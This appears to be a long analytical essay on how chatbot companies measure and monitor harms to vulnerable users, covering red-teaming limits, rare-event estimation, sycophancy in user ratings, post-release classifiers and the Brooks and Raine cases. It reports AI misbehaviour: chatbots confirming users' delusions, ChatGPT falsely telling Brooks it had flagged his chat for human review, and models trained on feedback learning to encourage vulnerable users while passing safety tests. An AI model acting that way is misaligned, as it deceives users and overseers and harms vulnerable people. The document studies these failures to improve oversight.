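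The average works out to about 22 hours per person. That is enough for many short attacks, but a tester reproducing a spiral of several hours a day would use it up within a week.

Later system cards show a similar emphasis. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology, along with feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners on real uses. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards for many different requests. Automation removes the shortage of testers, but a program that searches for jailbreaks will not detect a model agreeing too readily with a frightened man. OpenAI covers mental health with separate simulated conversations, but its largest published red-teaming effort has gone into stopping attackers.

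These priorities are defensible, since one successful biological attack could kill a great many people. They also make the total number of red-teaming hours almost useless as a measure of a vulnerable user's safety.

Outside testers also have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the outside testing periods given in system cards. The UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research also tested Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken too long. Testers who already have a script can run a month's worth of conversation in an afternoon, but they can't write and check a new script in three days.

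Even a red teamer with enough time differs from a vulnerable user because he is usually mentally well. When he pretends to believe he can edit reality, he knows the chatbot's encouragement is nonsense, and he can stop whenever he likes. If his messages sound too composed, the model may also behave better with him, as the chatbots in SIM-VAIL did with the psychologically healthy user. Employers cannot ethically ask anyone to become ill, though they could hire clinicians or people who have recovered from a chatbot-related crisis.

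Testers with the same briefing may also use the same stock tactics, which may not carry over to real conversations. If 400 people all try the same 20 approaches, the company learns only how the chatbot responds to those 20.

A transcript of a failure also doesn't show how often that failure happens, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. Red teamers who search hard can find behaviour so rare that no user would ever encounter it, and they can miss common behaviour by looking in the wrong place. A manager who wants to launch can therefore dismiss a worrying transcript as a fluke, and the red team has no failure rate to cite in response.

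### Estimating a rate from few samples

Researchers have developed several ways to get that number without running tens of thousands of conversations. These methods start from the fact that a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely a thousand times and then harmfully once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, choosing the most likely words, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each question, 74.0% of the questions got at least one harmful reply.

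Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict what will happen when many more people use the model. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, first estimate for each test prompt the probability *pᵢ* that it produces the bad behaviour. The chance of at least one bad reply to *n* different prompts is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

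which is the earlier formula with a separate failure rate for each prompt. Most of the risk usually comes from a few very dangerous prompts, and a small test probably doesn't include the worst ones. The researchers therefore look at how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases, and extend the trend.

In their model, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a bad reply with probability 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^−4. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest results in the test.

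When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. When they used 1,000 test prompts to forecast the chance of at least one bad reply, the average error was about a factor of 20. A company could learn from such forecasts that a failure is coming, but not whether to expect 50 cases or 1,000.

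The experiments covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, but included no distressed users. They extended the trend by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular chatbot receives at least a million times as many prompts in a day as a test of 1,000 prompts contains. Most importantly, the method assumes that test prompts come from the same mix as real ones. If the test includes no deluded users, the forecast will miss the failures specific to them. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the prompts from past use or a small trial release.

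Angell and colleagues save samples in a different way, known as importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that misbehaves often, collect its replies, and correct for how much less likely the original model would be to write each one:

estimated rate = (1/*k*) × Σ [*P*(reply from original) ÷ *P*(reply from unsafe version)] × *h*

Here *k* is the number of replies, and *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one. Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful replies out of 500, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of this size, and that their method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model over and over.

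The method again beat simple repetition in a test of sycophancy with 20 leading questions and two small models. A company could use it to compare successive versions of its chatbot on the same prompts. Outsiders mostly can't use it, because it requires access to the model's internals.

Users who mean the same thing can face very different risks depending on their wording, so a precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to another. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the questions, the probability of a harmful reply sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19% for the model Phi-4.

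Other researchers have borrowed techniques from physics. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and chemistry, and warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It starts many replies at once, pauses them partway, copies those that seem to be heading towards the failure and drops some of the others.

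Each partial reply carries a weight, so the copying does not distort the estimate. Suppose 2 of 100 partial replies look worrying and together carry 2% of the weight. The method might replace them with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.04%, and cut the other 98 replies to 50. If 5 of the 50 copies end in a harmful reply and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average even if the method is bad at picking out worrying replies, although it is then less efficient. They say simple repetition may take about a million samples for a failure of 1 in 100,000. Their method also lets a company reuse replies if it later changes its definition of a failure, as companies have had to do with delusions and emotional reliance.

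So far, this work mostly concerns single replies to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to whole conversations with a simulated user, but have not tested the extension. The method multiplies together the corrections for every reply in a conversation, so after a hundred turns a handful of conversations could dominate the estimate.

These methods are also designed to find rare bad replies. With GPT-4o, delusional users were rare, but bad replies to them were common enough to find by hand once the conversation contained a long delusional history. A company can estimate the overall rate of such a failure by multiplying the share of affected users, from production data, by the failure rate in realistic tests. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania, its 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and the assumed failure rate of 3% give about 17,000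 people a week. If both percentages could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true number could be between about 1,900 and 150,000. Even the lowest figure would give a company reason to investigate before a launch, but outsiders cannot make the calculation until the company publishes the share of affected users.

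## User ratings and usage figures that point the wrong way

People harmed by a rare chatbot failure often keep using the chatbot and don't rate it badly, so ratings and usage figures can fail to reveal the harm. Someone who believes a chatbot has uncovered a plot against him, for example, is grateful for its help and comes back every day, so he looks like a satisfied customer in the company's figures.

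In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But a return rate doesn't show whether someone found good help or can no longer cope without ChatGPT.

### Why people approve of replies that mislead them

Most people, vulnerable or not, like a reply that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

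In those live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than the others did and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. Across the experiments, participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "honest".

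The experiments had no neutral reply, so they can't show whether people enjoy flattery or just dislike criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found more evidence of the second. They tested one OpenAI model by default, with no special instructions, and with instructions to put accuracy first, flatter mildly or flatter strongly. In an automated test where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%.

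About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated neither flattering version significantly higher than the default. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference, and the tasks gave people little chance to catch factual errors. Still, a company that relied on ratings like these would be discouraged from making its chatbot franker, and might not notice if the chatbot became far more sycophantic.

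### One and a half million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group, looks for this problem in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next, the study measures "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes.

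To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. A small Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model summarised the rest and rated them from "none" to "severe". The researchers read descriptions of groups of similar conversations instead of individual conversations. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the rates below are approximate.

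| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user relies on Claude for moral judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

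The researchers calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases of severe reality distortion daily. Claude usually agreed with a false belief the user already had rather than making one up. It used words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built on the answer.

Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which was the subject of about 40% of all conversations.

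The researchers also recorded four conditions that might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and treating Claude as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900, according to Anthropic's summary. Disempowerment potential was generally more common when each condition was more severe.

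About 1 in 2,100 conversations had signs that the user had already adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 had signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some people had sent relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because many people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

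### How users rated these conversations

The ratings come from a second dataset of 563,612 Claude conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the clicks were thumbs up. The table compares conversations with each type of distortion to that overall rate.

| Type of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had actually happened |
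|---|---|---|
| Reality | Higher | Higher |
| Value judgment | Higher | Substantially lower |
| Action | Higher | Substantially lower |

People liked all three types of conversation at the time. Those who had followed Claude's moral verdicts or sent messages it had written often came to regret it, and their ratings fell. Those who had adopted a false belief kept rating Claude well, even when they appeared to have acted on that belief. A company that waits for bad ratings might therefore miss users' delusions, even if it finds out about a breakup message that went badly.

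The contrast is partly a result of how the researchers identified these cases. They often recognised a distorted action from the user's expressed regret, and users who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. They recognised an adopted belief from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and users who write that are likely to click thumbs up. The size of the gap is therefore hard to interpret, but a company that relies on clicks would face the same problem.

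Timing may also explain some of the higher ratings. The thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over the same period. These conversations were therefore concentrated in months when ratings were higher overall, but the researchers compared them with the average for the whole period. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so a shift towards personal subjects can't be the whole explanation.

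The two trends don't show that disempowering replies raised the ratings. Claude may have been failing less often at coding, which would have reduced complaints and made personal conversations a larger share of those rated. But a manager who watched only the average rating would have seen steady improvement while a serious problem became more common in the same data.

The ratings also come from a self-selected minority of users, who may react mainly to very good or very bad conversations. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. The study measures the potential for harm, so many of the people in these conversations may not have been harmed.

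Some users may also have good reasons to let Claude decide. In one of the study's invented conversations, someone with a report due that afternoon has not eaten by 1pm and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". In one reply, the chatbot tells them to eat, rest briefly and then work for 45 minutes. In another, it also tells them to eat first, but adds that they know their situation best and asks what sounds doable. The study classes the first reply as disempowering, though a tired and hungry person might reasonably prefer it. This objection is much weaker for reality distortion, since users hardly choose to be deceived.

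### From ratings to training

Companies rarely train a chatbot on clicks alone. They usually reward it using scores from a preference model, a program that learns from people's choices between replies how to score new ones. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Such training might be expected to correct for users' preference for replies that agree with them.

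The researchers used 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among its picks barely changed as the samples grew, though it should have fallen if the model disfavoured them. In the conversation about the unfinished report, the preference model scored the reply that simply took charge at 0.838 and the other at −0.139.

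Users' ratings suggest that they strongly liked these replies. The preference model did not favor the replies as strongly, but it did not reliably penalize them either, so training on its scores would leave the problem roughly unchanged. Adding users' clicks as a further reward, as OpenAI did for the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, could make the problem worse.

Training on user feedback can also teach a model to single out vulnerable users, even if no one intends it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Most users approved of sound advice, but a few, described as gullible or overdependent, approved of being encouraged. Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the model learned to encourage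 them while behaving properly with everyone else.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement raises their approval from 20% to 90%. If the model changes its replies only to them, other users' ratings don't fall, and average approval rises by 1.4 percentage points (0.02 × 70). Training rewards that gain, however few people it comes from.

The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When the researchers mixed safety examples into the training, the models did better on safety tests but kept much of the harmful behaviour. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to treat vulnerable users differently from the people who usually test it. It doesn't show that any company's chatbot has learned to do this, because the feedback was simulated and the users' descriptions made their vulnerability easy to detect.

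### From ratings to launch decisions

A small group of users can change the chatbot's behaviour in training but is too small to change the result of an A/B test. Suppose a new version is tested on 300,000 users, of whom 1,000 are vulnerable. Among the other 299,000, the share who return daily rises from 40% to 40.5%, which adds 1,495 daily users.

If the vulnerable users become dependent, the share of them who return daily might rise from 40% to 60%. That would add another 200 people, and the overall rate would rise by 0.57 points. About an eighth of the apparent success would come from people the new version was harming.

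Now suppose instead that all 400 vulnerable daily users leave in distress. The new version still gains 1,095 daily users, a rise of 0.37 points. The company would probably launch it in either case, because the average can hide the harm even when the people harmed leave.

Once the new version launches, it becomes the standard for the next trial. By then, some users who wanted frank advice may have left, while those who like agreement remain to give ratings. Cheng and colleagues warn that this gives developers little reason to reduce sycophancy.

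### Measures that would do better

Asking people to rate advice once they know how it turned out would catch some of what immediate ratings miss. Someone who loved a breakup message on Monday may feel differently a week later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a version of this for training, in which evaluators see a simulation of what happens next before rating. It argues on theoretical grounds that such hindsight generally makes the trained model serve people better.

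After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025 it said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but gave no results.

Delayed ratings miss the same failures as immediate ones when the user still believes the chatbot. The users in the worst condition may also be the least likely to answer. A follow-up survey would therefore need to ask about more than satisfaction, such as whether the person has stopped seeing friends or made a large financial decision because of the chatbot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) suggests, as future work, interviewing people about what they did with the advice they received.

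Companies can split results by risk group without contacting anyone, and Anthropic reports doing something close to this by splitting results by subject. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up only 12% of the conversations but accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (12% × 25% = 3% of all conversations, out of 9%).

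User objections help explain Claude's sycophancy. People objected to Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other subjects, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did. An objection may mean that Claude gave an honest answer, so a company that counts every objection as a failure would train its chatbot to give in.

Anthropic used these patterns to write training examples for its next models. It then tested the new models by having them continue conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, though Anthropic acknowledges that other changes between the models may have contributed. Examining the conversations users share through the feedback button, whatever rating they gave, is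 a better use of the button than relying on the ratings.

Splitting results by subject does not separate vulnerable users from others, because a person in crisis may ask about tax and a healthy person may ask about a difficult marriage. OpenAI comes closer to separating them by reporting figures for conversations with signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional reliance. These figures do not depend on whether the user liked the reply.

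A company could refuse to launch any version that gives vulnerable users more harmful replies, even if everyone else likes it better. It would need enough conversations with vulnerable users to measure the change, and it would have to agree on a margin for error before the trial. This rule probably wouldn't improve ratings, since users showed no meaningful preference when OpenAI added safety summaries to ChatGPT.

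## Monitoring after release, and what happens to a warning

Monitoring can find failures that users don't report because they enjoy them. But it works only if the company searches for the right kind of failure, a classifier scores the conversation above some threshold, and a person or program acts on the alarm.

### What OpenAI searched for

In early 2025 OpenAI was not searching for these failures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. In each of these, someone is abusing the product, and the company can close that person's account. But if ChatGPT has convinced a man that he lives in a simulation, closing his account would not correct the chatbot.

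OpenAI also received warnings from users and from its own research. When enthralled users wrote to Sam Altman in March 2025, he forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this "got it on our radar". The same month, OpenAI and MIT published a study of how ChatGPT affects its users, which included a month-long trial with 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

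The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months, until reports appeared of how badly some users had been affected. The colleagues' doubts were reasonable, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more, but OpenAI could have checked how its heaviest users were doing without proof of cause and effect.

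By November 2025 OpenAI was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. The table combines that description with the company's August 2025 account of how it handles threats.

| What the system detects | Who or what deals with it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Automated systems and human reviewers | OpenAI blocks and reports it |
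| A user's plans to harm others | A small team trained on OpenAI's usage policies | The team can ban the account |
| Signs of acute distress | An automatic router | A different model takes over and can point the user to crisis resources |
| Possible serious self-harm by a teenager with a linked parent account | Trained reviewers | OpenAI may notify the parents |

A human may therefore review the conversation when an adult threatens someone else, but an adult who is himself in danger mostly gets a better reply from the chatbot. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* makes a similar distinction: people who appear to be planning violence can lose access, while ChatGPT directs people in distress to local crisis services, professionals or loved ones. None of these arrangements clearly covers an adult who is cheerful, barely sleeping and sure he has made a historic discovery.

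### Why most alarms are false

A program can compare an uploaded image with a list of known illegal ones, but it has to guess whether someone who writes "I can't do this any more" is suicidal or frustrated with a tax return, and it will sometimes guess wrong. When true cases are rare, even a good classifier raises far more false alarms than correct ones.

Such a classifier has a sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, and a specificity, the share of harmless conversations it does not flag. If 100 of a million conversations are true cases, the rate is 1 in 10,000, the same as the share of ChatGPT messages in which OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania. With a sensitivity of 90%, the classifier catches 90 cases and misses 10. With a specificity of 99%, it wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which is 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, or about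 1 in 112.

If *b* is the base rate (the share of conversations that are true cases), *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alarms that are real is

*s* × *b* ÷ [*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*)]

Catching the ten missed cases would hardly change the result. The table shows how much more depends on specificity.

| Specificity | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
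|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 99.99% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a warning, but it will then miss more true cases. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a test of one way to set the threshold. A language model judged each of 30 invented dialogues five times for signs of a parasocial relationship, a one-sided emotional bond, and the researchers compared three rules for combining the five verdicts. Suppose each verdict catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that the errors are independent. If one positive verdict out of five is enough, the system catches practically every true case but flags 5% of harmless conversations. If all five must be positive, the system flags almost no harmless conversations but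 misses 41% of true cases. In practice, the same model tends to repeat its mistakes, so combining five verdicts helps less than in this example.

The company can also have a slower, more thorough model check every alarm. If that model is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones remain, few enough for people to read.

Counting alarms per user also helps. Suppose a million healthy people each send 100 messages a week, and each message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a false alarm. About 95,000 people will set off at least one alarm that week, but only about 150 will set off three or more. Some users with many alarms will be fine, such as a nurse or a crime novelist whose work keeps bringing up the same subject. But someone whose count rises week after week deserves a closer look.

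Whether 111 false alarms for every real one is too many depends on how the company responds to an alarm. If it shows a helpline number, about 10,000 people see a message they didn't need, but the same error rate is intolerable if it sends police to people's homes. A sensible company would use a low threshold for showing the helpline message and a much higher one for anything that involves other people.

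A company would need to read even fewer alarms to learn that its chatbot has a problem. Among 500 alarms picked at random from the 10,089, four or five should be real, and the chance of finding at least one is about 99%. One person could read them in a few weeks. A company that can't reach everyone in danger because of false alarms should still know that such people exist.

### How much people can read

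A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alarm and reads for six hours a day gets through 180 in a five-day week. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Reviewing one conversation for each of them would take about 6,700 reviewers, even if the classifier never raised a false alarm.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. A woman it calls Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

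A team that reads alarms even slightly slower than they arrive will soon be reading them too late to help someone in a crisis. Suppose 1,000 alarms arrive each day and the team reads 800. After a month, 6,000 are waiting, and if the team reads them in order, a new one waits more than a week. The team can read the most severe alarms first, but then it may never reach the mild ones, and a delusional spiral can look mild for weeks. Reading a conversation late can still show the company what its model did wrong.

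OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to leaked documents described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026). Among other things, they train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human-like. The contractors don't see usernames, so they can't contact a user who seems to be in danger. They could still report patterns, such as a recurring delusion, if OpenAI gave them a simple way to do it.

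### Allan Brooks reports his own case

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Their conversation lasted 300 hours and exceeded a million words. ChatGPT told him the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and an energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about flaws in the internet. He stopped believing ChatGPT after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

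Brooks then tried to report the problem, telling ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" for the company to review. When he doubted this, it insisted that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident.

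None of this was true. Steven Adler studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) explains that ChatGPT could not request a human review and could not know whether an automatic system had flagged the chat. Although Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, ChatGPT was so insistent that he asked the company whether it had added the ability to request a review. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

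A chatbot's false claim that it has alerted the company can stop a complaint, because a user who believes the company already knows has little reason to write to it. Adler mentions another distressed user who thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. He recommends giving chatbots an accurate list of their features and testing whether they describe themselves honestly. A company could also search its logs for replies in which the chatbot claims to have alerted staff. The wording is distinctive, so the search should produce few false alarms, and many of the users it found would be trying to report something serious.

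Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself about a "deeply troubling experience". He described the severe psychological effect on him, said he feared for other users and offered full transcripts. After some exchanges with an automated screener, he got a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. The next message was about hallucination and advised him to click thumbs down on bad answers. He wrote again, attaching files of excerpts, and again got no sign that anyone had dealt with the details.

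Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, since it receives an enormous number of questions and many support workers have no training in handling a crisis. But Brooks only needed someone to recognise what kind of message he had sent and forward it, and a classifier for incoming emails could do much of that. The false-alarm and privacy problems are much smaller for support emails than for chats, because far fewer people write to support than use ChatGPT, and those who do have chosen to contact the company.

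### What the classifiers found in Brooks's chats

OpenAI also had tools that could have flagged the conversation while it was in progress. Earlier in 2025, it had developed a set of classifiers for its research with MIT and published them for anyone to use. Adler ran them on a sample of 200 messages from Brooks's chats. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*).

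These classifiers score the chatbot's behaviour, so they don't depend on the user sounding ill. Brooks's messages might have looked like those of an excited amateur mathematician, but ChatGPT's replies were abnormal almost throughout the conversation. That consistency also makes the rarity of such cases less of an obstacle, because a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of single messages will almost never flag 170 out of 200 in a healthy conversation.

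The percentages would be more informative alongside the same figures for ordinary chats. ChatGPT's default model that May was the sycophantic GG, so the classifiers might also have flagged a lot of harmless flattery. If OpenAI had run the classifiers on a random sample of traffic after the April rollback, it would have learned either that conversations like Brooks's stood out or that the model it had just restored scored poorly in general.

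Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI's classifiers could detect the excessive validation but that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved responses to people in distress, strengthened safeguards and begun encouraging breaks. In the statement Nolan quotes, OpenAI does not say whether anyone had been using the classifiers. If Adler is right, OpenAI had built a suitable detector for research but had not connected it to any process for acting on the results.

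### Adam Raine and the alleged flags

The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death alleges a failure at a later stage, in which the system flagged his messages but nobody responded. The family's *First Amended Complaint* says that OpenAI's moderation technology scored every message and image he sent for categories such as self-harm and violence. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline".

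According to the complaint, 181 of the flagged messages scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. A 90% threshold would have removed about 94% of the alarms and still left OpenAI with 23 about the same boy. A rule based on the number of alarms would have needed to account for how much he wrote, which the complaint says eventually exceeded 650 messages a day. With a classifier of 99% specificity, a healthy person who wrote that much would set off about 45 alarms a week. The high scores and the steady rise are therefore more informative than the total.

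The complaint also alleges that the system recognised injuries in photographs he sent in March and early April, but gave a self-harm score of 0% to his last photograph, which showed his preparations. Anyone who had read the earlier messages would have understood the picture. The family argues that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations, and that doing so would have revealed the escalation.

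The complaint says OpenAI never stopped any of these conversations, although ChatGPT refuses and stops when people ask for copyrighted text. The comparison is effective but not entirely fair, because cutting off a teenager who has just said he wants to die could make things worse, whereas refusing to print a song lyric harms nobody. Involving a person would have been better, but in April 2025 OpenAI had no system for alerting parents.

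It is also unclear whether anyone at OpenAI could have seen these flags at the time. The figures already appeared in the original complaint of August 2025, quoted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), and a plaintiff normally gets a company's internal records only after filing a lawsuit. The complaint attributes the score for the last photograph to the Moderation API, which OpenAI also offers to outside developers, so the family's lawyers may have run Adam's saved chats through it after his death. If so, the figures show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but they don't prove that it raised alarms as he wrote.

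OpenAI's public response focuses on Raine's conduct and on how his family has presented the chats. Its lawyers argue that Raine broke the terms of use, disguised his intentions and deliberately got around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT itself had suggested he might be asking on behalf of a fictional character. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The statement does not mention the flag counts.

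Insurance Journal (2025) also reports OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. If that is true, the chatbot repeatedly detected the danger but responded in the same kind of way the hundredth time as the first. At a crisis line, somebody would have decided by the hundredth call that telling the caller to see a doctor wasn't working.

After the lawsuit, OpenAI introduced a system that alerts parents only if the teenager has agreed to link accounts, the classifier detects the danger, and trained reviewers judge it serious. To use invented figures, if a fifth of teenagers at risk have linked accounts, the classifier detects 90% of the cases among them, and reviewers confirm 90% of those, the system would alert parents in about 16% of all cases.

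The alerts may also fail. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that they had. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says that tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that protections promised in "ChatGPT for Teens" weren't working as described. OpenAI could find such faults itself by having testers pose as teenagers in crisis and checking whether the alert arrives.

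### Searching for falling moods

All these classifiers look for problems the company has already thought of. In early 2026 OpenAI described a way to find problems nobody has named yet. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) starts from the idea that people's mood often worsens when a chatbot serves them badly, even if they don't complain or don't know why.

Reasoning models search past conversations for a drop in the user's mood. When they find one, they look for anything ChatGPT did that might have caused it, quote the evidence and rate the fault from 0 to 7. They then group similar cases to show staff patterns. OpenAI uses mood only to decide which conversations to examine. It does not train ChatGPT to keep people's mood up, which would risk making it flatter users again.

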